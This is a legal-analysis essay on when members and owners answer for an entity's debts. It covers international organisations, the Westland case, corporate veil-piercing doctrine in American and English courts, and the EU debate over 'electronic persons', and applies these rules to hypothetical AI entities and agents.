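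The words "towards the injured party" exclude promises that members make only to each other. If members agree to cover an organisation's losses, a victim cannot enforce that agreement unless it gives rights to outsiders. As an example, the Commission cited a treaty provision that made the European Community's agreements binding on its member states. The European Court of Justice had explained that the provision created no obligations for those states toward countries outside the Community.

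Reliance can arise without a promise, when members lead someone to reasonably assume that they would step in if the organisation could not pay. A small membership may support that assumption, but the Commission would weigh it with all the other circumstances and did not presume that outsiders could rely on the members. Only the states that accepted responsibility or encouraged the reliance are responsible, so a creditor may have a claim against only two of an organisation's twenty-two members.

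Even then, article 62 presumes that the member's responsibility is subsidiary. The Commission reasoned that members accept responsibility only in exceptional cases, and then probably intend to cover only what the organisation cannot. Evidence can rebut the presumption, for example by showing that a state agreed to be jointly liable from the start. If the £10 million debt in the earlier example were compensation for a wrongful act, a member that had accepted responsibility would normally owe the £6 million that the organisation could not pay.

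When no member has accepted responsibility or encouraged reliance, the victim depends on the organisation's own money. Article 40 requires the organisation to take all appropriate measures under its rules to ensure that its members provide enough for it to compensate victims, and requires the members to take whatever measures those rules impose. The Commission warned that compensation would be at risk if an organisation had not budgeted for it. But the members' duty to provide funds comes from the organisation's rules, and the Commission concluded that they owed the victim nothing directly.

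More than a dozen governments had told the Commission that they opposed any such direct obligation. Belarus agreed in general but suggested a special rule of subsidiary responsibility for some organisations, such as those that exploit dangerous resources. Iran thought the members whose role in decision-making had contributed to the harm should bear most of the burden. Several international organisations wanted the Commission to propose an obligation for members as a new development in the law. The organisations had an interest in this, since they would otherwise have to pay alone.

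### The Westland Helicopters arbitration

The Commission's example of reliance comes from the Westland dispute, which had first produced a much broader ruling. In 1975 Egypt, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates founded the Arab Organization for Industrialization to build an arms industry. Westland, a British manufacturer, agreed to help it produce helicopters. After Egypt made peace with Israel in 1979, the other three states withdrew and announced that the organisation would close. Westland began arbitration against the organisation and all four states.

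In March 1984 the arbitrators ruled that the organisation's contract, including its arbitration clause, bound the states even though they had not signed it. They reasoned that states that go into business together are liable for the resulting obligations unless they have excluded that liability. On this view, the members of the Tin Council would probably have had to pay, because their treaty did not exclude their liability.

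Egypt challenged the ruling in Switzerland, where the arbitration took place. A Geneva court annulled it as far as it concerned Egypt, and the Swiss Federal Supreme Court confirmed the annulment in 1988. The Swiss judges regarded the organisation as legally independent of its members, so its signature could not commit Egypt to arbitration.

The arbitration continued against the other three states. In a second award, in July 1991, the arbitrators said the special circumstances of the case had encouraged outsiders to trust in the organisation's ability to meet its commitments "because of the constant support of the member States". The International Law Commission used this passage to illustrate reliance and did not adopt the general presumption of 1984. The case is therefore good evidence that members' conduct can make them liable, but weak evidence that membership alone can. Westland had also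 chosen to deal with the organisation, as the Tin Council's banks had.

### How much authority the rules have

The 2011 articles would not have settled the Tin Council case, because they cover breaches of international law. The Commission expected that people suing an organisation in a national court would usually rely on national law. Failing to repay a loan governed by English law is a breach of contract, but not in itself a breach of international law. The articles also exclude harm from acts that international law does not prohibit, unless the organisation has breached some other obligation, such as a duty to take preventive measures. The Lisbon resolution also covers an organisation's obligations under the law of a particular state.

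Neither text is a treaty. The International Law Commission's guide *Responsibility of international organizations* records that in 2011 the Commission recommended considering a convention at a later stage. The General Assembly took note of the articles in five resolutions between 2011 and 2023 but did not adopt a convention.

Governments disagree about whether the articles on the responsibility of international organisations should become a convention. The UN Sixth Committee's *Responsibility of international organizations* summarises a 2023 debate in which some wanted a convention for legal certainty, while others objected that there was too little practice to justify one. They also disagreed about whether the articles reflected existing customary law, which binds states without a treaty, or proposed new law. Some wanted to drop the subject from the agenda. The United Nations' *Programme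 of work* provisionally scheduled the next debate for 21 October 2026.

The Commission acknowledged that it had little practice to draw on. Organisations rarely submit disputes to courts, and they and their members are often unwilling to disclose correspondence about claims. The Commission also accepted that its articles did not necessarily have the same authority as its earlier articles on states.

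The French international lawyer Alain Pellet argues, more basically, that the Commission followed its rules for states too closely. Organisations are not states, and he thinks the difference should have had "rather radical consequences" for their responsibility. The Commission maintained that it had considered each rule separately and had not assumed that the same principles applied to organisations. Pellet's objection is even stronger against applying the rules to companies and software.

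The Commission has since turned to how people can bring claims against international organisations. It adopted draft guidelines on first reading on 29 May 2026, according to the University of Vienna's *ILC Guidelines on settlement of dispute to which International Organizations are parties* (2026). Governments can still ask for changes before a second reading.

Draft guideline 9 requires respect for organisations' immunity, and draft guideline 10 balances this by requiring organisations to provide appropriate ways of settling disputes with private parties. In *Statement of the Chair of the Drafting Committee*, Rolf Einar Fife (2026) explained that this duty requires organisations to make an effort but does not guarantee a particular result. The drafters also wanted the choice of procedure to take account of any disparity between the two sides.

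Such a duty might have helped the banks that had lent to the Tin Council without an arbitration clause, because it would have given them somewhere to bring their claims. It would not have made anyone other than the Council liable for the debts.

### Applying the rules to an AI developer

These rules do not govern companies or AI systems, but they can serve as an analogy in which a developer corresponds to the member state, an AI entity to the organisation, and ordinary national law to international law.

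Suppose a developer sets up an AI entity that sells security tests, in which an AI agent tries to break into clients' computer systems and reports the weaknesses. The developer is the entity's only member and gives it $200,000. The agent mistakes a hospital's network for a client's and disables the appointment system, which costs the hospital $3 million.

The developer would be responsible for directing and controlling the break-in if its engineers had told the agent to test the hospital's network, knowing that the hospital had not agreed. It would be responsible for aiding the break-in if they had noticed it and kept supplying computing power to help it continue. Approving the entity's annual budget would not be enough to make the developer responsible.

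Training the model is a harder case. It influences everything the agent does, so in one sense the developer has far more control over the agent than any member state has over an organisation. But articles 58 and 59 require knowledge of the circumstances of the wrongful act, and a developer that finished training months earlier would not know that its agent was inside a hospital's network. A claimant would have to rely on ordinary negligence law and show that the developer should have foreseen and prevented this kind of mistake.

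The exemption for members who follow the organisation's rules would also be easy to abuse. States have to agree on a treaty with one another, whereas a developer can write its entity's charter alone. The developer could include a clause that treats any instruction it gives as part of the entity's normal decision-making. A court that borrowed the exemption would have to ignore such a clause, or developers could avoid the control test through careful drafting. Coercion adds little as a separate ground for liability, because a developer that can rewrite its agent does not need to threaten it.

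Circumvention would require an obligation that the developer was trying to avoid. A statute might, for example, require developers to carry $5 million of insurance before testing other people's security, without mentioning AI entities. A developer that moved its testing business into an uninsured entity to save the premium would meet all the conditions of article 61, even though the statute did not bind the entity. The entity would be doing work that the statute covered, the developer would have caused it to do so, and the developer would have broken the law by doing the same work itself without insurance.

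Without such a statute, the argument is much weaker. A developer that sets up an entity to limit its losses is pursuing its own interests, but under the Lisbon resolution that is not a reason for liability. Setting up a thinly funded entity would count as circumvention only if the developer already had a duty to provide more money or insurance. Intention would also be hard to prove, since most developers could give some other reason for setting up the entity.

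The developer would accept responsibility if it guaranteed the entity's debts. A guarantee in the clients' contracts would protect the clients but not the hospital. A promise in the charter to top up the entity's bank account would be made to the entity, so the hospital probably could not enforce it. The hospital would have a claim on this basis only if the developer had promised to compensate anyone the agent harmed.

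Reliance could arise without any promise. The developer might put its name on the entity's website, pay its bills when it ran short, and settle a few early complaints from its own funds. A company that rented servers to the entity might then reasonably assume that this support would continue, much as the arbitrators thought Westland could. The case for reliance would be stronger if the entity had only one member. But the hospital had never heard of the entity and could not have relied on anyone behind it. Advance notice under article 9 would not help the hospital either, because the hospital had no decision to make.

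So the hospital's loss falls outside the rules on control, circumvention, acceptance and reliance if the developer had an honest reason for setting up the entity, gave no order, made no promise, and did not know what the agent was doing. If the developer also took reasonable care, the hospital recovers at most $200,000 from the entity and bears the remaining $2.8 million. Critics of AI personality worry about this kind of ordinary accident, which can happen without anyone acting in bad faith.

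The less prominent provisions of the Lisbon resolution might help the hospital more. If the entity closed and its charter did not provide for its remaining debts, article 11 would treat the developer as having accepted them, and article 7 would treat the hospital's claim the same as a lender's. A developer could avoid this by adding a sentence to the charter.

A legislature could prevent that by adapting Belarus's suggestion about dangerous resources. It could make developers liable for any damages their AI entities could not pay for specified hazardous work, such as breaking into computer systems. The hospital would collect $200,000 from the entity and $2.8 million from the developer without having to prove control, intention or a promise. The developer would lose limited liability for that work, so it would have good reason to insure the entity before its agent connected to anyone's network.

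## When courts look behind a company to its owners

If no statute makes a developer liable for its AI entity's debts, an unpaid victim can still ask a court to pierce the corporate veil. Judges developed this remedy for companies, and American company statutes rarely mention it. Easterbrook and Fischel compared it to lightning, calling it "rare, severe, and unprincipled", though they went on to argue that the decisions make more economic sense than this description suggests. Even if they are right, a victim also needs to be able to predict when a court will order an owner to pay.

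### Walkovszky v. Carlton

In about 1962 a taxi hit John Walkovszky in New York City and severely injured him. The taxi belonged to Seon Cab Corporation, which had two taxis and apparently carried only the minimum insurance, $10,000 per taxi. William Carlton was a shareholder in Seon and in nine other companies with two taxis each. Walkovszky alleged that the ten companies shared their finances, supplies, repairs, employees and garages, and operated as a single business. The taxis seem to have been mortgaged, and the city's rules apparently protected the valuable taxi licences from creditors. Seon therefore had little besides its insurance to pay him with.

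Walkovszky sued the driver, the companies and Carlton, who asked the court to dismiss the claim against him before trial. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, sided with Carlton by five votes to two. Judge Fuld wrote for the majority that the law allows people to set up a company specifically to escape personal liability, but that courts will pierce the veil "to prevent fraud or to achieve equity". He relied on the law of agency to decide when courts should do so. Under that law, an owner who uses control of a company to further his own business, and not the company's, is liable for what the company does.

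Fuld separated two claims that Walkovszky's complaint had combined. If the ten companies were really one business, Walkovszky could collect from all ten. To reach Carlton's own money, he had to show that Carlton was running the taxis as a personal business, for example by moving his own funds in and out of the companies whenever it suited him. Walkovszky had not alleged this in any detail. Fuld contrasted the case with an earlier one in which a company called Terminal had to pay for an accident involving a taxi owned by one of its affiliates. Terminal had put its name on the affiliates' taxis and had serviced, inspected and dispatched them.

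The majority also held that a company's lack of money is not enough to make its owner liable. Thousands of drivers each owned a single taxi through a company with the minimum insurance, and a ruling against Carlton on that ground would have applied to them too. The majority said that if the $10,000 minimum was too low to protect the public, the legislature should raise it.

Judge Keating dissented. He thought Carlton and his associates had deliberately given the companies too little capital and drained their income as it came in, although a fleet on the streets 24 hours a day was bound to injure people. In his view, the legislature had meant the $10,000 insurance minimum for owners who could not afford more cover, not for owners whose profits would have paid for it. He would have made a "participating shareholder" of such a company personally liable if it had started with too little capital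 for the liabilities certain to arise. Owners would not be liable if the business earned too little to buy more insurance, or if adequate funds later ran down. This exception would have protected many of the single-taxi drivers the majority was worried about.

The court had left Walkovszky free to rewrite his complaint, and he did. In 1968 an intermediate appeal court, in a decision also called *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, voted four to one to let the new complaint go ahead. The dissenting judge thought it still failed to show Carlton doing business in his individual capacity. The published decisions do not record who paid Walkovszky in the end, or how much.

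### The American test

Piercing rules differ between American states, but a claimant usually has to prove both control and wrongdoing. According to Huelskamp and Ao's *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, the owners must have dominated the company so thoroughly that it had no independent existence, and used it for fraud or another improper purpose that caused harm.

*Lowendahl v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad*, an influential 1936 New York decision, requires more than ownership of all the shares to prove control. The owner must have dominated the company's finances, policy and business practice in the transaction at issue, so that the company had "no separate mind, will or existence of its own". Some courts look instead for a "unity of interest" between owner and company, but the evidence is similar. For example, the owner might have paid household bills from the company's account, kept no separate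 records, held no meetings, or treated the company's property as their own.

States disagree most about what wrongdoing a claimant must show. Delaware courts require fraud or something like it, whereas North and South Dakota accept injustice or unfairness. An unpaid debt does not usually count as injustice, because then every insolvent company would meet the test. Undercapitalisation counts, though few courts pierce the veil on that ground alone. The claimant must also connect the wrongdoing to the loss, so a pedestrian injured by a company could not rely on its failure to hold annual meetings.

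In 1986 the Supreme Court of Texas relaxed its test for piercing the corporate veil to include "constructive" fraud, a breach of duty that need not involve dishonesty. Businesses objected, and in 1989 the legislature again required actual fraud for contract claims. SMU's *Texas Business Court Rejects Delaware-Style Veil Piercing, Enforces Texas’ Statutory Standard* describes a recent dispute over a $29 million investment that Lensabl, an online eyewear company, never received. The court dismissed the piercing claim but let a fraud claim proceed, and a claimant who can prove that someone lied often doesn't need to pierce the veil.

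Lawyers have long complained that these tests are vague. In 1926 the American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that the subject was "enveloped in the mists of metaphor". But Thompson (1991), in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, points out that precise rules might invite more abuse, because investors and their lawyers would plan around them. That is a fair defence, but vague tests still make it hard for someone to decide whether a lawsuit is worth paying for.

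Courts are also careful to treat affiliated companies' money as separate. According to *The litigation hazards of corporate formalities and how to avoid them* (2025), the US Supreme Court held in *Dewberry Group v. Dewberry Engineers* that a court could not count affiliates' profits as those of a company that had infringed a trademark. A group that earns its profits in one company and takes its legal risks in another can therefore protect those profits from a claimant, unless the claimant also sues the profitable company or persuades a court to pierce the veil.

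### The English rule

English courts pierce the veil much less readily. Aron Salomon, a leather merchant, sold his business to a company in which he held all but six of the shares, and his wife and five children held one each. The company owed him money secured on its assets, so he ranked ahead of its ordinary trade creditors when it failed. In *Salomon v. A. Salomon & Co. Ltd.* (1897), the House of Lords held that he did not owe the company's debts. Lord Herschell asked why it should concern a creditor whether seven people owned the capital or one person owned almost all of it.

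The English courts applied the same approach to people who, unlike a lender to Salomon's company, could not have checked the company beforehand. In *Adams v. Cape Industries* (1990), American workers exposed to asbestos tried to enforce a Texas judgment against the English parent company of the group that had supplied the asbestos. The Court of Appeal refused to pierce the veil. It held that a group may arrange its companies so that liability for future activities falls on one of them and not another, "whether or not this is desirable".

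The modern rule comes from the UK Supreme Court's decision in a divorce case, *Prest v Petrodel Resources Limited and others* (2013). Michael Prest owned a group of companies that owned several houses, and his wife Yasmin wanted the houses as part of her settlement. Lord Sumption argued that earlier judges had confused two principles, which he called evasion and concealment.

The evasion principle allows a court to pierce the veil. New Law Journal quotes a definition under which the principle applies when a person is already subject to a legal obligation, liability or restriction and deliberately evades it, or frustrates its enforcement, by interposing a company he controls. The court may then remove only the advantage that the company's separate personality gave. In *Jones v. Lipman* (1962), a man agreed to sell his house, changed his mind, and transferred it to a company he controlled.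 The court ordered both him and the company to complete the sale.

When a company has been used to hide who really owns property or who carried out an act, the court identifies that person under the concealment principle. Counsel's *Stripping away the veil of deceit* reports that Lord Sumption called this "legally banal" and said that it does not involve piercing the veil.

Michael Prest had not used the companies to evade any obligation to his wife, so the court did not pierce the veil. But he and the companies had withheld evidence, and according to the court's *Press Summary of Prest v Petrodel Resources Limited and others* (2013), the judges inferred that full disclosure would have shown him to be the real owner of the houses. The court declared that the companies held seven properties on trust for him, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2013). The companies therefore had to transfer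 the properties to his wife.

The evasion principle almost never helps accident victims. An owner has no obligation to a pedestrian until the accident happens, so setting up a company beforehand does not evade one. The International Law Commission's article on circumvention has a similar gap. On Lord Sumption's test in *Prest*, Walkovszky would have lost in England even with a better complaint, though some of the other judges were unwilling to rule out further exceptions.

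### How often courts pierce the veil

Thompson collected 1,583 American cases decided up to 1985 and found that courts had pierced the veil in 40% of them. A study published in 2010 used broader searches to collect 2,908 cases decided up to 2006 and found a rate of 49%. The rates in the two studies differ most in tort cases.

| Type of case | Thompson | 2010 count |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 40.2% of 1,583 | 48.5% of 2,929 rulings |
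| Contract claims | 42.0% of 779 | 46.2% of 1,730 |
| Tort claims | 31.0% of 226 | 47.8% of 377 |
| Fraud claims | no separate category | 61.0% of 400 |
| Claims against individuals | 43.1% of 786 | 51.7% of 2,047 |
| Claims against parents or other companies | 37.2% of 637 | 41.2% of 889 |
| Publicly traded companies | 0 of 9 | 0 of 4 |

Thompson found that courts pierced the corporate veil less often in tort cases than in contract cases. Most lawyers had expected courts to favor tort claimants, who never chose to deal with the company. Many of the contract cases involved misrepresentation, which almost always led courts to pierce, but contract claimants still did better when he excluded those cases.

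In the 2010 count, tort claimants did slightly better than contract claimants. Its separate category for fraud does not explain the difference from Thompson, because moving the fraud claims back into contract and tort widens the tort claimants' lead. Other features of the count may matter more. It excluded claims under several kinds of statute and cases decided without a trial, so it would presumably have left out *Walkovszky*, which the court decided on the complaint alone. The result also varies by period, with tort claimants ahead by 53% to 46% up to 1985 but behind by 43% to 47% from 1986 to 2006.

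Other studies disagree. Boyd and Hoffman (2010), in *Disputing Limited Liability*, followed disputes through federal court records and found that voluntary creditors were more likely to succeed in piercing the veil. A count of 213 British cases from 1885 to 2014 found a higher rate of piercing in tort than in contract. More recently, Barnard and Oh, in *Humans, Machines, and the Corporate Veil*, used large language models to classify piercing opinions and concluded that the conventional wisdom was "not so wrong after all". If American courts do favour involuntary creditors, they probably do so only slightly, and far less strongly than Hansmann and Kraakman recommend.

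American counts of veil-piercing cases consistently show that owners of small companies are the most exposed to personal liability. In Thompson's sample, courts pierced the veil of half the companies with a single shareholder and 35% of private companies with more than three. They refused in five of the six cases against passive shareholders. Boyd and Hoffman concluded that defendants can do "very little, apart from being very big" to protect themselves.

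These percentages do not show how often an unpaid victim could make an owner pay. Thompson warned that reported cases may not represent even the disputes that reach court, because most of those settle. Suppose that small companies leave 1,000 injured people unpaid, and that 900 of them never pursue the owner because the company kept proper accounts or the owner has no money. Of the other 100, 60 settle and 40 get a judgment, and courts pierce the veil in 16 of those 40 cases. The success rate among decided cases is 40%, but courts pierce the veil for only 16 of the 1,000 people.

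The rate is also a poor measure of how strict the law is. If courts made piercing easier, owners would settle the strongest claims and more people would bring weak ones, so the rate might soon return to where it was. *Bankruptcy Veil-Piercing* makes the related argument that such selection casts doubt on conclusions drawn from differences in success rates. In Texas the rate rose from 39% to 60% in the three years after the 1986 decision, but that figure rests on only fifteen rulings. Selection is also a reason for caution about Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen's finding, in *If the Veil Doesn’t Fit*, that piercing rates have fallen since Thompson's study.

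*Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil* (Gevurtz, 2025) provides better evidence on whether the decisions are unprincipled. It examined cases in which courts had pierced the veil. In about three-quarters of them, the court could rationally have found that the owners had deceived creditors or improperly removed the company's assets. Most lawyers accept both as good reasons to make owners pay. But someone hit by a taxi has usually not been deceived about the taxi company's finances, so an accident victim would often have to show that the owners had improperly removed assets.

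### Making owners pay without piercing the veil

A victim may have a claim against the owner for the owner's own conduct. The company remains a separate person, and the owner is liable in the same way as any other wrongdoer.

In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the federal government sued a parent company for the cost of cleaning up pollution at its subsidiary's chemical plant in Michigan. The US Supreme Court held that the parent would owe the subsidiary's share only if a court could pierce the veil. But the parent would be directly liable under the pollution statute if it had operated the plant itself, which required it to "manage, direct, or conduct operations specifically related to pollution". Setting general policies and supervising the subsidiary's budget would not be enough. Sharing directors would not be enough either, because courts presume that a person with posts at both companies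 acts for the subsidiary when running the subsidiary's business. The court sent the case back for further findings, partly because a manager who worked only for the parent had played a conspicuous part in dealing with the plant's toxic waste.

English courts have held parent companies liable for their own negligence. In *Chandler v. Cape* (2012), a man had developed asbestosis after working for a subsidiary of Cape, the group that had defeated the American asbestos workers in 1990. The subsidiary no longer existed, and no insurance covered his illness. The Court of Appeal held Cape liable because it knew about the conditions at the factory, understood the dangers better than the subsidiary did, and had taken some responsibility for the employees' health. Cape's legal separation from its subsidiaries, which had protected it in the earlier case, did not prevent it from being liable here.

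*Vedanta Resources v. Lungowe* (2019) extended this reasoning to people outside the company. About 1,800 Zambian villagers alleged that a copper mine had poisoned their water, and they sued both the local company that owned the mine and its British parent, Vedanta. The UK Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed in England. It said a parent may owe a duty of care if it takes over, supervises or advises on the management of the relevant activity, but not merely because it owns the subsidiary. A parent may also owe a duty if it publicly claims to supervise its subsidiary and then fails to do so. Vedanta had published environmental standards for the whole group. The companies settled in 2021 without admitting liability, so no court decided whether Vedanta had been negligent.

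A creditor can also recover assets that a company has moved out of reach. Most American states let creditors undo a transfer if the company made it to hinder them, or if the company received too little in return and was left with unreasonably few assets for its business. English law has similar rules. In *Walkovszky*, the majority noted that if Walkovszky won a judgment against Seon, he could then sue to recover any dividends and property the company had wrongfully distributed. This remedy is more predictable than piercing, but the creditor usually recovers only what was taken. If a company owes $900,000 and its owner improperly withdrew $200,000, the creditor can recover up to $200,000 from the owner.

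### An owner who gives no instructions

AI agents create a new problem for these rules, because the owner of a business no longer has to make its day-to-day decisions or hire anyone to make them. Suppose a woman sets up a company, puts in $50,000, and gives an AI agent control of its bank account. She tells the agent only to make money by delivering food. The agent leases ten delivery robots, buys the minimum insurance of $100,000, and raises the robots' top speed because faster deliveries earn more. One of the robots hits a cyclist, whose losses come to $900,000, but the company can pay at most $150,000.

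To pierce the veil in most American states, the cyclist would first have to show that the owner controlled the company. But the owner did not choose the robots, the insurance or the speed. Much of the usual evidence is also missing, because the agent keeps perfect accounts, records every decision, and never mixes the company's money with the owner's. Under *Lowendahl*, the owner's lawyers could argue that the company had a separate mind, since the agent made every decision that led to the accident.

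The cyclist's lawyers could reply that the owner chose the agent and its goal, takes the profits, and could switch the agent off at any time. They could argue that a company has no independence when its only decision-maker is software its owner set up. This argument is reasonable, and a court might accept it if, for example, the owner had told the agent to send her all the company's spare cash every week. But every sole shareholder can choose a company's goal and replace its managers, and courts do not treat that power alone as control. The argument would therefore probably fail if she had given the agent only a broad goal.

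Even the more generous rule in Keating's dissent might not help claimants. It applied to a "participating shareholder", and the California decision he relied on, about a child who drowned in an undercapitalised company's swimming pool, made owners liable only if they took an active part in the company's affairs. An owner who leaves everything to an AI agent could say that she took no part. If the entity had no owner, there would be nobody to apply the test to.

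The control test therefore gives owners a reason not to supervise their agents. An owner who checked the robots each week and ordered changes would make cyclists safer, but would also create evidence of her control. Owners can already keep their distance by hiring a human manager, but a manager who carelessly sets a dangerous speed is personally liable to the person injured, and so has a reason to be careful. If an AI agent replaces the manager, the injured cyclist loses a possible defendant.

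In England the cyclist would do no better, because the owner had no obligation to him when she set up the company. The concealment principle would help him only if property in the company's name really belonged to her, or if she had secretly been giving the orders. The agent's records might then be valuable evidence of who had given it which instructions.

A negligence claim against the owner looks more promising. The cyclist would argue that she was careless to let an untested agent run heavy machines in traffic without a speed limit or anyone watching. Her lack of instructions would then support his case. Even if *Vedanta* protects shareholders who do not intervene, the cyclist could sue her over her own actions, because she chose the agent and put it in charge of the business. She might answer that she was acting for the company as its director. In American law that is not normally a defence,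 because people are liable for torts they personally commit even when they act for a company.

A developer that owned the entity through a subsidiary would be harder to reach in this way. Under the approach in *Bestfoods*, a court would presume that engineers with posts at both companies were working for the subsidiary when they set up the agent there. But if the developer also designed the agent, the cyclist could sue it for careless design whether or not it owned any shares. He would have to show, for instance, that reasonable testing would have revealed the agent's tendency to trade safety for speed.

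If the owner had tested the agent, capped the robots' speed and paid someone to monitor them, she would probably not have been negligent, and the cyclist would bear at least $750,000 of his losses. *Confronting the Duty to Capitalize in Veil Piercing* (2025) proposes making business owners liable in negligence to unpaid tort victims if they fail to give their companies enough money. The cyclist would then have to show only that $150,000 was unreasonably little for a company with ten robots in city traffic, not that the owner controlled the agent. A court that followed the majority in *Walkovszky* would probably reject this claim and say that if $100,000 of insurance was too little, the legislature should raise the minimum.

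## The European Parliament's electronic persons

A legislature can require the owners of dangerous machines to carry more insurance, which the court in *Walkovszky* declined to do. In 2017 the European Parliament considered such a requirement for robots. It also raised the possibility that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" and owe compensation themselves. Parliament had turned against the idea by 2020, and the European Union has never created an electronic person. But the debate led lawyers to ask what legal personality for robots would add to ordinary insurance.

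### What Parliament asked for

The European Parliament explained its reasoning in *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution of 16 February 2017. Ordinary liability rules work when a victim can trace a robot's act to a manufacturer, operator, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided it. Parliament feared that robots learning from their own experience would do things nobody had foreseen, and that victims would be unable to tell who should pay. A claim against the manufacturer under the product liability rules of the time would also be difficult, because the victim had to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the damage.

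Part of this reasoning is weak, because the same resolution acknowledged that the law could hold manufacturers, owners and others strictly liable, meaning liable even if they had taken reasonable care and no one could have foreseen the accident. Parliament's better argument was that victims might not be able to find the right defendant.

In paragraph 59, Parliament asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to "explore, analyse and consider the implications of all possible legal solutions". It listed six:

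- compulsory insurance for some categories of robot, which producers or owners would buy, as with cars
- a compensation fund that would do more than cover uninsured damage
- limited liability for a manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who paid into a fund or shared in buying insurance
- either one fund for all smart robots or a separate fund for each category
- a public register linking each robot to its fund and showing who had contributed
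- in the long run, a legal status for at least the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause"

None of this became law. Parliament cannot introduce EU legislation, so it asked the Commission for a proposal on liability and only a study of electronic persons. It also stated that, at least for the time being, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot", and that a trainer's responsibility should increase with the robot's autonomy and the length of its training. This is hard to reconcile with making the most autonomous robots responsible for themselves. Parliament's definition of a smart robot required some physical form, so an AI agent consisting only of software would probably not have qualified.

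The last option attracted most of the criticism, but the third would have created a liability shield more directly, because an owner who had paid into the fund would have had limited liability whether or not the robot was a person. Elsewhere in the resolution, Parliament restricted this by saying that a future law should not reduce compensation just because a robot had caused the harm, except for damage to property. On that basis, the shield could have limited compensation for a shopkeeper's burned stock but not for a pedestrian's broken leg.

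### A robot with its own account

The best argument for electronic persons concerns accidents that involve several firms. Suppose a delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian and causes her €600,000 of harm. One firm built the robot, another wrote its navigation software, a third supplied the maps and a fourth ran the deliveries. The pedestrian can prove that the robot hit her, but not which firm made the mistake. If she has to prove fault, she could sue all four firms and lose every case.

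Now suppose the robot is a registered electronic person with an account that the four firms have funded. The pedestrian sues the robot, proves that it hit her and collects from the account. The firms, which understand the technology far better than she does, can argue afterwards about which of them should refill the account.

She would be much better off, but not because the robot is a legal person. She can find out from the register where to claim, as she could from the number plate of a car, which is not a legal person. The account pays her, but an insurance policy of the same size would pay her as much. She does not have to prove fault because the scheme makes the robot strictly liable, but a legislature could make the delivery firm strictly liable instead. If the robot were a person but had no account or insurance, she would have a judgment against a damaged machine with no money to pay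 it.

Personality might still protect the account if the delivery firm went bankrupt, because the firm's lenders could not seize money that belonged to the robot. This is called entity shielding. But the lenders could not seize a fund run by an independent body either, and an insurer would still have to pay the pedestrian.

Personality could also make the pedestrian worse off. Suppose the account holds €250,000 and the navigation firm is found to have ignored a known fault. If the firms remain liable alongside the robot, she can collect €250,000 from the account and sue the navigation firm for the other €350,000. If the robot is liable instead of them, she bears that €350,000 herself. Parliament did not specify which arrangement it meant.

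### The open letter of 2018

In March 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, wrote an open letter urging the Commission not to create electronic persons. By 8 June, 257 people had signed it, including experts in AI, robotics, ethics and law, according to a signatory's account in RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018). The letter described the idea as "nonsensical and non-pragmatic" (quoted in Euronews, 2018).

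Gizmodo quoted three of the letter's arguments. The signatories thought that Parliament, influenced partly by science fiction, had overestimated "even the most advanced robots" when it suggested that nobody could prove liability for the robots' actions. They also argued that a legal status modelled on human beings would give robots human rights, such as rights to dignity and pay, which would conflict with people's rights. They said the status could not be modelled on companies either, because companies have human beings who represent and direct them.

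The first argument was reasonable in 2018 but has become weaker as AI systems have grown more capable and autonomous. The second addressed something Parliament had not proposed. Mady Delvaux, the member from Luxembourg who drafted the report behind the resolution, replied that Parliament never meant to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to analyse the legal issues (Agence Europe, *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*). A legislature can also choose which rights a legal person has; companies, for example, have no right to dignity. The third argument is stronger, because a victim who cannot collect from an electronic person may have nobody else to sue. But a statute could require every electronic person to have a human representative.

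The most relevant objection to a liability shield came from Kate Darling, a robot ethics researcher at Harvard who was not involved with the letter. She told Gizmodo that electronic personhood "sets the wrong incentives for manufacturers". She added that a cat makes its own decisions too, but the law does not hold the cat responsible. Her objection applies no matter how capable robots become. If a manufacturer no longer pays for accidents, it has less reason to prevent them.

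At a seminar in Utrecht that May, other scholars questioned whether the EU had the power to grant robots legal personality. RENFORCE Blog reports that Sybe de Vries thought that a treaty provision on the single market might one day be a basis for it, but that a whole new civil law regime for robots would be hard to achieve.

### The Commission's experts

The Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies concluded in *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019) that autonomous systems did not need legal personality for the purposes of liability. It reasoned that existing people or organisations had generally created the risk, even when a machine was fully autonomous. If the law failed to reach them, the group thought new rules aimed at them would be better than a new kind of legal person.

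The group accepted that an electronic person could in theory have only duties and no rights. But an entity can pay compensation only if it has assets, so someone would have to fund it, and the amount they put in would cap what victims could recover. Victims with larger losses would try to sue the people behind the machine, which the group called "piercing the electronic veil". Many would probably fail, as many do when they try to pierce the ordinary corporate veil.

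The experts considered a hypothetical self-driving car that was liable in place of its operator. Somebody would still have to pay for its insurance or give it money. If that money was too little, victims would have good reason to pursue whoever benefited from the car. If it was enough to match the compensation available under existing law, making the car a person would be "a mere formality". The group limited this conclusion to liability and took no position on whether an AI system might, for example, sit on a company's board.

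Its alternative was to make the operator strictly liable for technology that could cause serious harm in public places. The operator is whoever controls the risk and benefits from the activity. In one of the group's examples, a robot carrying heavy parts leaves a factory because its sensors have failed, and it hits a passer-by. The factory's operator should pay even if neither it nor its staff did anything wrong. When both a user and a firm that continuously updates the system count as operators, strict liability should fall on the one with more control over the risk.

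The group also addressed the problem of the four firms. If several firms work together to supply parts of a single commercial and technological unit, and the victim can show that at least one part caused the harm in a way that triggers liability, she should be able to recover the full amount from any of them without showing which part failed. Whether firms count as one unit depends on factors such as joint marketing and how closely their products depend on each other. The pedestrian could then collect from up to four firms, and no fixed account would limit her claim. For frequent or severe risks, the group suggested compulsory insurance, with compensation funds for victims who had valid claims but could not collect.

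### Parliament's second resolution

On 20 October 2020 the European Parliament adopted *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. Parliament now agreed that AI systems did not need legal personality, because the harm they caused nearly always resulted from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Where nobody could trace a harmful act to a particular human decision, the law could hold liable everyone who created, maintained or controlled the risk.

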